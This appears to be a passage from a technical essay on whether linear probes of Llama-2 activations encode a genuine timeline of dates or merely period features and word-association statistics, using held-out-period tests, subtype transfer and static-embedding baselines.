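This prediction is wrong by 278 years for someone who died in 1750. The probe places people from the sixteenth, seventeenth, nineteenth and twentieth centuries at 1550, 1650, 1850 and 1950, which are all closer to 1750 than the prediction is, so the proximity error is 0.4. Averaged over all ten centuries, leaving a century out raises the error from 0 to about 0.28. The error stays below the chance level of 0.5 because the average year is a better guess than a random one. Real activations are noisier than ten clean switches, but a rise from 0.115 to 0.119 is very hard to explain with this model.

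Probes can also fail this test. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of training, the error for Llama-2-70B more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164. When they left out boroughs of New York City, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance. Garg found that the spelling of the New York place names alone predicts their location with an R² of 0.33, about as well as the Llama-2-70B probe, probably because many names include a borough or a street number. A borough's name is the kind of feature the objection describes, and it doesn't help a probe that wasn't trained on places in that borough.

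For historical figures, however, the test is fairly easy to pass. The Llama-2-70B probe's typical error is about 180 years, nearly twice the width of the gap, and even someone who died in 1750 is only 50 years from people in the probe's training data. A probe that handled the missing century badly could therefore lose little accuracy. The gap is also narrower than the typical error for headlines (one year against about a year and a half), but it is wider for artworks (ten years against seven). Leaving out a period raises the 70B model's error by 3% for figures, 10% for headlines and 16% for artworks, so the loss is larger where the gap is wider relative to the typical error.

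The losses for artworks and headlines are also largest in the largest model, but I think this trend is only weak evidence for the sorting account. Larger models might have sharper features for particular decades and years, which would favour that account, but their predictions are also less noisy, which makes the same small misplacement easier to see.

### Overlapping and nested periods

Gurnee and Tegmark concede that their test doesn't fully rule out period features, because a model could have a hierarchy of them whose boundaries don't match decades or countries. A small example shows how such features can pass. Suppose each switch covers two centuries and the switches overlap:

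| Person died in | 1500–1699 | 1600–1799 | 1700–1899 | 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | on | on | off | off |
| 18th century (left out) | off | on | on | off |
| 19th century | off | off | on | on |

A probe fitted on the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, with a very small penalty, has an intercept of 1750 and gives the four switches weights of −50, −50, +50 and +50. It correctly places the seventeenth century at 1650 and the nineteenth at 1850. For the eighteenth century, which was left out of the fit, the weights of the two active switches cancel, so the prediction is 1750, the middle of the century. The probe can therefore date a century it was not fitted on, even though no switch in this model measures time.

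Nested periods help too, though less. Suppose the model has a switch for each century and another for the early modern period, from 1500 to 1799. If the eighteenth century is left out of training, the probe can still use the early modern switch, because it learned that switch's weight from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. It would place eighteenth-century people around 1600 or a little earlier, which is about 150 years too early for most of them. An error of this size is easy to miss when the typical error is 180 years.

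The overlapping switches pass the test only because neighbouring centuries share them. If centuries shared switches at random, so that the eighteenth shared one with the twelfth and another with the twentieth, the prediction for the missing century would usually be wrong. The model with overlapping switches therefore encodes the order of the centuries through the switches they share. This makes the choice between a timeline and period features less stark than it seems, because a lookup that gives similar activations to people from neighbouring periods already has much of what one would want from a timeline.

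Gurnee and Tegmark suspect, but didn't test, that the real structure is a mixture of this kind. The model would have reference points at several levels of detail and represent each item as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. For example, it would represent someone who died in 1790 as partly eighteenth-century and partly nineteenth-century.

Modell's analysis of the artworks shows how the same activations can support both descriptions. The best-predicted function of the release date was almost exactly the year. But Modell also rotated the five most predictable functions at layer 16, replacing them with five mixtures that contain the same information. Modell chose the rotation to make each mixture close to zero over most of the range, and the results roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A weighted sum predicted these mixtures with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44, about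 half the score for the year itself. Lower scores are expected because a function that is high for only a decade or so is hard to predict with a probe whose typical error is nine years. The analysis doesn't show that either set of functions is more real than the other.

A smooth curve would also let a probe fill in a missing period. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that written years lie on such a curve. Its largest coordinates change slowly with time, so the years on either side of a gap nearly determine the positions of the years inside it.

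### Order within a century

Barenholtz tested whether the probe also orders names within a century. A timeline should put someone who died in 1710 before someone who died in 1790, while a pure century sorter would treat them alike. Barenholtz subtracted each century's average from the true years and from the predictions, then correlated what was left. A pure century sorter scores 0 on this measure and a perfect timeline scores 1. Llama-2-7B scored 0.12 and Pythia-2.8B scored 0.10.

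Barenholtz concludes that no representation in the comparison orders people meaningfully within centuries, and that language models outperform simple word vectors mostly at placing people in the right century. The within-century correlations are too weak to be useful, but they are about what one would expect from a real timeline with this much noise.

To see this, suppose that the probe reads a genuine timeline and that its errors are equally large at every date. A least-squares probe pulls its predictions towards the average year, but this doesn't affect correlations. After undoing the pull, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of σ√((1 − R²)/R²), where σ is the spread of all the death years. Within a century the true years have a spread of only 29 years, so the expected correlation is

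r = 29 / √(29² + σ²(1 − R²)/R²).

With σ = 450 and Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.78, the noise is about 239 years and r is 0.12. With Pythia's R² of 0.70, the noise is about 295 years and r is 0.10. Both r values match the measured ones, though they match this closely partly by luck, because the real errors aren't equally large at every date. Still, the weak order within centuries follows from the overall size of the errors and is not separate evidence against a timeline.

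The correlation of 0.12 is, if anything, evidence against pure century sorting, which would give a correlation of zero. It is small but clearly not due to chance, which would typically produce a correlation of about 0.01 with more than 7,000 test names. However, the probe could also produce it by sorting names into overlapping periods, because people who died late in a century would partly resemble those who died in the next.

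A second result has the same explanation. Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for that person's true century. This discards all order within centuries, yet it raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94. Averaging over hundreds of people also removes most of the noise, leaving the pull towards the average year. A noisy timeline would then give an R² of about 1 − (1 − 0.78)², or 0.95.

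The probe doesn't reliably sort people into centuries either. If it always identified the right century and guessed the middle, its median error would be 25 years, but for Llama-2-7B it is 95. Nearly half of the predictions are therefore off by a century or more, which always puts a person in the wrong century, and many smaller errors also cross a century boundary. If the smaller errors are spread evenly, only about a quarter of people end up in the right century. "Placing people in the right century" can therefore only mean putting them in roughly the right part of history.

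Barenholtz also removed century membership from the activations, which amounts to subtracting from each name's activation the average activation for that person's century. He then fitted a new probe to what was left. The subtraction removed less than 4% of the variation in the activations, but R² fell to 0.00 for both models.

R² would fall almost to zero even with a perfect timeline, so the drop doesn't favor the sorting account. On a timeline, each century's average activation is one step further along, and subtracting the averages removes those steps. Only a person's position within the century remains, and that accounts for 0.4% of the variation in death years. Barenholtz used the subtraction to study what remained beyond century membership, and the weak order within centuries did survive it, at 0.13 for Llama-2-7B and 0.09 for Pythia.

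### Leaving out a whole era

A harder version of the missing-period test gave much less favourable results. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five groups of nearly equal size by year of death, left out each group in turn, and fitted probes at layer 19 of both models. Across all predictions for the omitted groups, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.78 and 0.68 with a random split of the same people. Averaged word vectors scored below zero. Barenholtz concludes that none of the representations generalises well to missing periods.

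The median errors for each group, in years, show where the failure lies:

| Period left out | People | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to AD 1150 | 6,861 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 7,334 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 7,426 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 7,456 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 7,507 | 328 | 337 |
| None (random split) | all | 139 | 101 |

For the three middle groups, the Llama-2-7B probe does nearly as well as with a random split, even though more than two centuries are missing from its training data. The probe fails at the two ends, where it has to predict dates earlier or later than any in its training data. R² depends on squared errors, so these two groups account for most of the shortfall.

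The good results for the middle groups need to be compared with a baseline. If the model had a separate feature for each period, the probe would give everyone in a missing group the average year of the other four groups. Judging from the group sizes and the overall spread, this average is probably near 1400 when 1386 to 1599 is missing. Guessing 1400 for that group would give a median error of about 100 years, so Llama-2-7B's median error of 108 years isn't evidence of a timeline. When 1151 to 1385 is missing, guessing the average of the other groups would be off by about 180 years. Llama-2-7B does better than that, but Pythia doesn't.

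The group from 1600 to 1814 is the most informative. Guessing the average of the other groups would be off by about 350 years, while the median errors are 97 years for Llama-2-7B and 133 for Pythia. Both probes interpolate across two missing centuries. This is better evidence for an ordered representation than the single-century test, because the gap is wider than the probe's usual error.

The language models' overall R² scores of 0.19 and 0.11 are low, but well above what the same baseline would score. Always guessing the average of the other groups would give an R² between about −0.4 and −0.5, because leaving out a late group makes the average earlier and leaving out an early group makes it later. Even for deaths after 1814, the models' errors of about 330 years are roughly half the baseline's.

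Still, if the model had a straight timeline with an even scale, the probe should do better than that at the ends. Some of the error comes from the fitting, since ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average of the training years. For a death around 1900, with no training examples after 1814, this pull would account for perhaps 130 of the 337 years of error. The rest could be because the timeline is curved, or because names from the last two centuries differ from earlier ones in ways a probe can't learn from the earlier names alone. Barenholtz's test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

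### Why the two tests disagree

The results with single centuries and with whole eras are compatible. When one century is left out of training, the probe nearly always has examples from both earlier and later centuries. It has to extrapolate only for the first and last of about thirty centuries, compared with two of the five groups in Barenholtz's version.

The centuries also differ greatly in size, averaging about 330 people each before 1150 compared with some 3,500 around 1750. Gurnee and Tegmark averaged over centuries, and if they weighted each one equally, roughly two-thirds of the average came from the centuries before 1150. Leaving out one of these early centuries removes only about 330 people from a training set of about 30,000, which hardly changes the probe.

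Proximity error also gives less weight to errors in the periods where the probe does worst. If the predictions are distributed roughly like the true dates, an error of 500 years in antiquity puts about 3,300 people, or 9% of the collection, closer to the true date than the prediction. An error of 100 years around 1750 puts about 7,000 people closer, or 19%. The 500-year error therefore counts 25 times as much as the 100-year error in R², but only about half as much in proximity error. A probe that places ancient people far too late but keeps them before everyone else can have a good proximity error and a poor R².

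When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of training, their probe similarly placed it in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert that layout into latitude and longitude. The errors on Barenholtz's end groups are large but smaller than those from guessing the average, which fits this description fairly well.

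Gurnee and Tegmark see further support in probes that used only a few principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R². They argue that the main components already contain the order, and that the probe needs the others to convert it into actual dates or coordinates. This argument is weaker than it seems, because some of the gap would appear even if the probe needed no conversion. R² can't exceed the square of the correlation, so predictions that correlate with the true years at 0.7 can have an R² of at most 0.49.

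### Artworks and headlines

The century results apply only to historical figures. Barenholtz did not analyse the artworks or the headlines, and tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B. The headlines cover about ten years of a single century, so sorting them by century would give an R² of zero. The artworks run from 1950 to 2020. If they were spread evenly, knowing only whether each came out before or after 2000 would give an R² of about 0.6. The Llama-2 probes score between 0.79 and 0.89, so they must distinguish periods much shorter than a century.

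The objection can also be made for shorter periods, since a model with a separate feature for each decade could score up to 0.98 on the artworks. The test with missing decades counts against fully separate features, because the 70B model's error rose only from 0.105 to 0.122. There is also some evidence of order within decades. Bai and colleagues found a weak rank correlation within five-year periods, which is about what a noisy timeline would produce. If those periods start in years ending in 0 or 5, each falls inside one decade, and a model that only sorted names into decades would score about zero.

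Headlines are harder to interpret because their words can mark overlapping periods. A president's name appears in headlines for several years in a row, so a probe that has never seen a headline from 2018 can still learn from 2017 and 2019 what the name "Trump" implies about the date. Garg's score of 0.45 from spelling alone shows how informative such cues can be. Error rises only slightly when a year is left out, from 0.182 to 0.200, but this may be due as much to the continuity of the news as to any timeline in the model.

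Barenholtz's measure of order within periods would be more informative for the artworks than for the historical figures, because the probe's errors on the artworks are smaller than a decade. For Llama-2-70B, the formula for a noisy timeline gives an expected correlation of about 0.37 within decades, compared with zero if the model only sorted works by decade.

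## Do different kinds of item share one year direction?

A probe that can place people from a missing century might still be useless for dating songs. Gurnee and Tegmark describe Llama-2's representations of time as unified across types of entity. That description could cover any of these claims:

- Subtypes within one dataset share a year direction, so a probe fitted on songs can also date books.
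- People, artworks and headlines share a year direction, so a probe fitted on death years can also put songs in order of release.
- Names and written years share a year direction, so "Mozart" and "1791" lie at about the same point along it.

A single timeline of the kind described earlier would make all of these true. Gurnee and Tegmark tested only the claim about subtypes.

### Leaving out a kind of item

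They worried that a probe might combine separate directions for different kinds of item. Suppose the model represents song dates along one vector, a, and book dates along an orthogonal vector, b. A probe with weights a + b would date both, because song activations don't vary along b and book activations don't vary along a. Its R² wouldn't distinguish it from a probe that reads one shared direction. But if the researcher left all the books out of the fit, the probe would learn only a and would predict roughly the same year for every book.

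Gurnee and Tegmark therefore repeated their missing-period test with subtypes, leaving out one at a time. The artwork subtypes are songs, films and books. The other two sets are presumably divided by the historical figures' occupations and the news desks behind the headlines. The table gives the proximity errors, averaged over subtypes, first with the subtype included in training and then with it left out.

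| Set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.164 → 0.168 | 0.153 → 0.159 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| Artworks | 0.224 → 0.305 | 0.207 → 0.283 | 0.159 → 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.199 → 0.289 | 0.171 → 0.266 | 0.144 → 0.219 |

If each subtype had its own separate year direction, and the probe placed every member of a left-out subtype in the middle of the range, the proximity error would be at least about 0.38 for evenly spread dates. Every result in the table is below that level, so the subtypes share at least some of what the probe uses. For the 70B model, leaving out a subtype does not raise the error for historical figures, but it raises the error for artworks about halfway to that level.

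Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probes largely generalise across entity types, with artworks as the main exception. This is a fair summary of the results for the 70B model, but in the two smaller models, performance drops slightly more on headlines than on artworks. Gurnee and Tegmark don't explain the drop on headlines. It may occur because different words indicate the year in headlines from different news desks. For example, a probe may learn to date headlines from the names of American politicians, which are less useful for dating foreign news.

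The perfect score for historical figures comes from the easiest version of the test. The items are all names of people, and a name's language and spelling give much the same clues for a painter as for a general. Garg found that spelling alone predicts death years with an R² of 0.60, which doesn't require the model to know who the person was. Barenholtz did not repeat the subtype test with static embeddings, so we don't know how much of the transfer word associations alone would produce.

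Gurnee and Tegmark never left out a subtype that makes up most of a dataset, so they never left out songs from the artworks. They showed how well a probe fitted mostly on songs dates films and books, but not how well a probe fitted on films and books dates songs. The ordinary error for artworks is 0.159 here but only 0.105 in the test with missing decades, partly because the error here excludes songs, which seem to be easier to date than films and books.

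Single neurons in the model's MLPs provide some further evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some whose response follows the date for every subtype in a dataset. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. Nobody fitted this neuron to dates, so it can't be a combination of separate features that a probe learned from labels. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose it because it resembled a probe fitted on all the subtypes together, which favours neurons that work across subtypes.

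### Right order, wrong offset

For the artworks, Gurnee and Tegmark note that the rank correlation stays high even when a subtype is missing from training. They conclude that the probe gets the order right but shifts the whole subtype earlier or later. Four invented books show how such a shift affects the scores:

| True year | Predicted year | Error in years | Other predictions that lie closer to the true year |
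|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1972 | 12 | 0 of 3 |
| 1970 | 1982 | 12 | 1 of 3 |
| 1980 | 1992 | 12 | 2 of 3 |
| 1990 | 2002 | 12 | 2 of 3 |

The predictions are in perfect order, so the rank correlation is 1. The proximity error is 0.42, not far from chance, and R² is −0.15, worse than always guessing the average year. Subtracting 12 from every prediction would make all three scores perfect.

It's easy to see where a shift like this could come from. Suppose the activation for a work is the sum of a part that depends on its year and a part that depends only on its type:

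h = y·u + t

Here y is the year, u is a year vector that all types share, and t is a vector that is the same for every book but different for songs. A probe with weights w and intercept b then predicts

ŷ = y(w·u) + w·t + b.

The term w·t is the same number for every book. If the training data includes books, fitting can set the weights so that this number is correct. Otherwise nothing constrains it, and the predicted year is off by the same amount for every book, even though the year vector is fully shared.

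Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the subtypes are distributed differently over time, which makes this worse. If the films in the training data are on average ten years newer than the songs, the probe can fit the dates better by treating film-like features as a sign of a later date. A novel shares some of these features because it also tells a story, so the probe may wrongly predict a later date for it. The type vectors are probably large, too. In Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis, the first several principal components of the activations grouped the items by type.

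A moderate shift would account for the whole loss. If release dates are spread evenly over seventy years, a proximity error of 0.159 corresponds to an average miss of about 0.159 × 35, or 5.6 years, and 0.271 corresponds to 9.5 years. With bell-shaped errors, adding about nine years to every prediction would raise the average miss from 5.6 to 9.5 years. This rough calculation doesn't prove that a shift is the cause. Correcting the predictions for each missing subtype by a single constant and measuring the error again would test this directly, but Gurnee and Tegmark don't report that.

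Still, the high rank correlation matters more than the proximity error in judging whether the items share a direction. If songs and books had separate directions, the order of the books would be close to random. The artworks are therefore evidence for a shared direction within the dataset, although they have the worst scores in the table.

### From one dataset to another

None of this shows that the death years of people, the release dates of artworks and the publication dates of headlines lie along the same direction. Gurnee and Tegmark did not apply the probe for one dataset to another. Searches of preprints and the web up to early December 2026 found no study that did so or that compared the angles between the directions.

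Results on other properties show that a shared direction can't be taken for granted. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) took a direction associated with correct answers on science questions and applied it to other benchmarks. It raised accuracy on world history questions by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points, but on a task about choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, it lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points in all three models tested. A direction for "correct answer" that seems general from one kind of question can therefore reduce accuracy on another.

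*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) considers a probe trained to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, then tested on blue ones. The result depends on the cosine between the red and blue shape directions. At 1 the direction is fully shared, at 0 the probe cannot distinguish blue squares from blue circles, and below 0 it labels them the wrong way round. The same reasoning could apply to dates, with death years in place of the red shapes and release dates in place of the blue ones.

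Two timelines can also have the same shape without sharing a direction. An and colleagues allowed for this when they compared the eras of Chinese and English writing. One of their methods adds an English era vector directly to the activations for a Chinese prompt, and another first rotates the English timeline to fit the Chinese one. If the timelines for people and songs differed by such a rotation, a probe fitted on people would fail on songs, even though the years of songs would also form a timeline.

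The obvious experiment is to apply the probe for death years to songs, but this would be a poor choice. The formula for a noisy timeline, used earlier for order within centuries, gives the Llama-2-70B probe a noise of about 200 years, while the release dates have a standard deviation of only 17. Even if the timeline were fully shared, the expected correlation would be

17 / √(17² + 200²) ≈ 0.08.

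A researcher could detect a correlation of this size with several thousand songs, but a small bias could also produce it. Testing the artworks probe on headlines from 2010 to 2020 would be much more informative, because that probe is much more precise, with noise of about 6 years. The headline dates have a standard deviation of about 3 years, so the correlation should be about 0.4 if the direction is shared and the noise is no greater for headlines.

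The angle between two fitted directions can easily be misleading. Each direction contains noise as well as signal, and in thousands of dimensions the noise in one probe is nearly at right angles to the noise in the other. If both probes contain exactly the same signal, and the noise in each is twice as long as the signal, their cosine is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. This is an angle of 78 degrees, which would make the two directions look almost unrelated.

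This is a problem for year probes because the ridge penalty affects how much of the noise ends up in the weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* reports that, for birth years in Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe had the smallest errors on the names used to fit it but was almost at right angles to the direction that best changed the model's answers. A strongly penalised probe was much closer to that direction. The angle between a death-year probe and a release-date probe could therefore depend as much on the penalty as on the model.

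A better measure gives less weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses such a measure for probes that separate true statements from false ones:

cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' predictions on the test items. It predicted, with an R² of 0.98, how well a probe for one kind of statement worked on another. The ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56. This makes it a good measure for comparing year directions, though it helps to check first how closely two probes agree when they are fitted on different halves of the same dataset.

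In the closest published experiment on dates, Takagi and colleagues tested each of their probes for birth year, death year and career start on the other two dates. The probes transferred well, and in Llama 3.1 8B the career probe ranked people by birth year better than the birth-year probe did. Interventions provide similar evidence. Heinzerling and Inui found that edits along a birth-year direction also change the death years a model gives.

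But these dates are strongly correlated to begin with. A probe that knew only roughly when someone lived would do well on all three. Takagi and colleagues therefore also computed partial correlations, which measure how closely the predictions follow one date once the other is held fixed. If birth years and career starts correlate at 0.95, and a probe's predictions correlate at 0.80 with both, each partial correlation is

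(0.80 − 0.80 × 0.95) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.95²)) ≈ 0.21.

Most of the apparent success thus disappears. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year probe had a partial correlation above 0.3 with birth year and below 0.2 with career start. The career probe also correlated more strongly with birth year, with partial correlations above 0.4 for birth year and below 0.2 for career start. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model encodes birth years more strongly and that career starts are entangled with them. It is often unclear when a career began, which could add to the effect.

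The experiment suggests that the model has one strong coordinate for when a person lived, but it can't show whether songs or headlines use the same one. The lopsided result is another reason to run the missing test on songs, because a probe can transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

### Names and written years

Theory gives some reason to expect names and written years to share a direction. In the model proposed by Karkada and colleagues, many words depend on one hidden time variable, which shapes all of their vectors. They tested this with months and found that a handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, even without data on which months occur together. They did not test whether people or events share a direction with calendar years.

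Researchers studied this question in 2024 in GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Each vector, called a feature, tends to be active on a recognisable set of tokens, such as "2008" or mentions of Barack Obama.

The researchers compared the vectors rather than the activations for particular names. They used autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features. Only the largest had more than a few features for single years, and most year features responded to a range of years or to the start or end of decades. Principal components fitted to the single-year features from 1900 to 2020 put only a few recent years in order. When the researchers added the features for ranges of years, the first two components arranged all the features in an arc, with later years further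 along it.

They then projected features not directly about calendar years onto the same two components. The angle around the arc roughly matched the era of these features too. A feature for Saddam Hussein came before features for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, followed by one for Donald Trump. They had fitted the components only to features for years, so the order of the politicians did not come from labels for politicians. This is an advantage over an ordinary probe, which is fitted on the dates of the kind of item it has to predict.

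But the evidence is mostly visual. The researchers labelled a random sample of features by hand and kept those that a person could assign to a period. The plot also leaves out 99.5% of the 49,152 features in the autoencoder it shows. The researchers give no correlation for the order as a whole, so we can't tell how often it fails. Some features are clearly misplaced. "Medieval" and "fascism" land at about the same time, and "knight" lands considerably earlier. The researchers suggest that this may reflect how often people used these words in different periods, rather than the periods the words refer to.

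The result also orders items by their angle in a plane, so it is not quite a year direction in the sense of a linear probe. A single weighted sum can reproduce such an order only if the years cover less than half a turn. The features for people and concepts also lie much closer to the centre than those for single years, which makes their angles less reliable. An error of 0.05 changes the angle by about 3 degrees at a distance of 1 from the centre, but by about 27 degrees at a distance of 0.1. This could explain some of the misplaced words.

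The timeline appeared only in the principal components of the year features, not as a single autoencoder feature or as a principal component of the whole collection of vectors. A clustering algorithm found the single-year features without labels, and their components gave nearly the same picture, so the researchers did not need to pick the years by hand. But they could not interpret any components of most other clusters. An ordered direction can evidently exist in a model without being among the largest sources of variation.

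*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a related result for a simpler property in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It fitted a probe for temporal preference, roughly a leaning towards sooner or later outcomes. A probe fitted on texts that only hinted at time worked almost as well on texts with explicit time markers. Names and written years differ in a similar way, since a name only implies a date. But this probe only has to separate two classes, which is much easier than putting centuries of names and years on the same scale. Here too, the direction didn't show up in the top principal components.

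## How much of the date is already in word associations

Vectors from much simpler systems than Llama-2 also contain a year direction. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent and grounded, and took their probe results as evidence for the latter. But they didn't run the same probes on vectors built only from word statistics, so their scores don't show how much of the date can be predicted from those statistics alone. Barenholtz ran this control on the historical figures, and similar ones on published results about places, pain and emotions.

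### Earlier work on places and dates

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) recovered the rough layout of the 50 largest US cities from how often their names occur together, as described in *Time after Time in Words* (Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues, 2015). *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) predicted the coordinates of countries from word vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested three early kinds of language model, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on 3,527 cities and found that they located cities no better than Word2Vec, a static embedding.

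Louwerse and colleagues extended the 2009 method to dates. They counted how often each pair of years from 1901 to 2000 occurs within five words, then arranged the years along a line so that years that often occur together lie close. The positions correlated with the calendar at 0.99. The same method gave a correlation of 0.74 for the order of eight Soviet leaders, but only 0.37 for 37 US presidents. The correlation for the presidents rose to 0.78 with vectors that also reflect the other words around each name. The method used no dates as labels, so the order came from the texts. But people who succeeded one another in the same job are an easy case, because writers have obvious reasons to mention them together.

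Word vectors don't capture every kind of date. Gupta and colleagues predicted countries' locations well from word vectors, but their predictions of founding dates were worse than always guessing the average. They argue that a word vector summarises all the contexts a word appears in, so it captures what recurs across them and can't easily hold a single fact such as Germany's founding in 1871. A death year is also a single fact, but it limits which events, titles and contemporaries appear around a person's name, so it is more like a country's location than its founding date.

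### Averaging the words of a name

Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, using three published sets of static embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. The average leaves out words missing from the vocabulary, but 97 to 98% of the names have at least one word in the vocabulary. The probe, the split into training and test names and the metric are the same as in the original study.

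| Input to the probe | R² for death years |
|---|---|
| Word2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.42 |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.50 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 |

In a random split of the same people, the median error was 191 years for Word2Vec and 174 for GloVe, compared with 139 for Pythia-2.8B and 101 for Llama-2-7B. The earlier test with 300 principal components suggests that the language models' longer activations explain little of their advantage.

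The averages mix information about the person with information about the style of the name. "Sagan" usually refers to the astronomer, so its vector largely reflects texts about him, and the average for "Carl Sagan" is close to a vector for the person. In "Blanche of Castile", the first two words don't identify anyone, but they suggest a medieval noblewoman. Name style can be detected without statistics about which words occur together, and Garg's spelling baseline scores 0.60, slightly higher than the best averaged word vectors. The vectors' scores of 0.42 to 0.57 are therefore weak evidence that a name's date can be inferred from the words that occur near it, because the style of the name could account for much of those scores.

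Still, averaged word vectors pass part of a test that seemed to be evidence for a timeline in Llama-2-7B. When Barenholtz left out everyone who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error for those people was 183 years with GloVe and 210 with Word2Vec. These errors are about twice Llama-2-7B's but well below the roughly 350 years from guessing the average, so word vectors can also interpolate across two missing centuries. Across all five omitted periods, GloVe scored −0.11 and Word2Vec −0.16, which is poor but better than the −0.4 to −0.5 from guessing the average. Filling in a missing period therefore doesn't require a network that processes the name.

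The results are similar for order within centuries. The correlation is 0.05 for the word vectors and 0.12 for Llama-2-7B, and the formula for a noisy timeline predicts about 0.06 for probes as inaccurate as those on the word vectors. On this measure, the word vectors are noisier than the language model but show no sign of differing in kind.

### One vector per person

Two people called John Adams have the same averaged word vector. To remove this handicap, Barenholtz also tested entity vectors, which belong to individual Wikipedia articles. Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, describe how to train them. Each entity e has a vector v, and each possible context item c has a second vector u. The model turns their product into a probability:

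P(c | e) = exp(vₑ · u_c) / Σₒ exp(vₑ · uₒ)

The sum runs over all items o in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the actual context of each entity more probable. That context consists of the words just before and after links to the entity's article, and the articles connected to it by a link in either direction. Two people who share many of these words and articles therefore end up with similar vectors. The spelling of the name plays no direct part, so these vectors are a cleaner test of association than the averages.

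Barenholtz matched the historical figures to their articles through Wikidata identifiers and found vectors for 63% of them. Some of the others may have had too few links, since Wikipedia2Vec requires at least five by default (*Learning Embeddings*). He fitted and tested every probe only on the people with vectors. The typical errors below are calculated from the standard deviation of their death years in the test set, which is 482 years.

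| Input to the probe | R² | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 246 |
| Entity vector | 0.80 | 216 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 204 |

The typical error is again a root-mean-square figure, and median errors are much smaller.

A table of fixed vectors, without any computation on the name, thus predicts people's dates more accurately than Pythia-2.8B and almost as accurately as Llama-2-7B. Most of this accuracy comes from having a vector for the person and not just for the words in the name. Averaged GloVe and fastText vectors scored only 0.53 and 0.61 on people with an entity vector, using probes fitted on all the training names.

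Entity vectors did worse than Llama-2-7B on places, so the near-tie on dates was not inevitable. They scored 0.79 on coordinates, compared with 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude with Llama-2-7B. Their median error was 2,448 km, more than three times Llama's 758 km.

### Subtracting what the words predict

Two sets of vectors can give similar scores for different reasons. Barenholtz therefore tested whether the date information in the activations overlaps with that in the averaged word vectors. He split the activations into two parts:

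A = SB + (A − SB)

Barenholtz used ridge regression to predict A, the table of activations with a row for each name, from S, the table of averaged word vectors. He fitted the regression only on the training names and did not use their death years. If B is the regression's weights, SB is the part of the activations that the word vectors predict linearly, and A − SB is the remainder. He then fitted a new probe for year to the remainder.

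For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33. Removing random directions that held the same share of the activations' variation changed the score little, so the amount of variation removed doesn't by itself explain the drop. Another control paired the names with the wrong word vectors, so the regression could predict almost nothing and there was little to subtract.

It is tempting to conclude that most of Llama-2-7B's year direction consists of word associations. But the size of the drop follows almost entirely from scores that are already known. In ordinary least squares, the remainder is uncorrelated with S, and R² values add up when two sets of inputs are uncorrelated. S and the remainder together also contain the same information as S and A together. Hence

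R²(remainder) = R²(A and S together) − R²(S).

Barenholtz also measured the joint score and found that adding the word vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations left R² at 0.78. GloVe alone scores 0.50, so the formula gives 0.28 for the remainder, close to the measured values. A small difference is expected because the measurements used ridge regression and new names, while the formula is exact only for least squares scored on the names used for fitting.

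The formula doesn't depend on how the model stores dates, so the test can't distinguish loose associations from an ordered coordinate. Even if a model had a perfect timeline, its score would fall from 1.00 to 0.50 after the same subtraction, because the words of a name already predict half of the variation in death years. The test measures how much date information the activations and the word vectors share.

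The joint score shows that the activations already contain practically everything GloVe can contribute about dates. The remainder's score shows that Llama-2-7B has a good deal of information about when people lived that isn't linearly available from the words in their names.

A similar measurement with entity vectors would be more informative. If Llama-2-7B and the entity vectors together scored no more than 0.82, the vectors would add nothing to the information in Llama. A joint score of, say, 0.88 would mean each contained a lot of information the other lacked, even though their separate scores are nearly equal.

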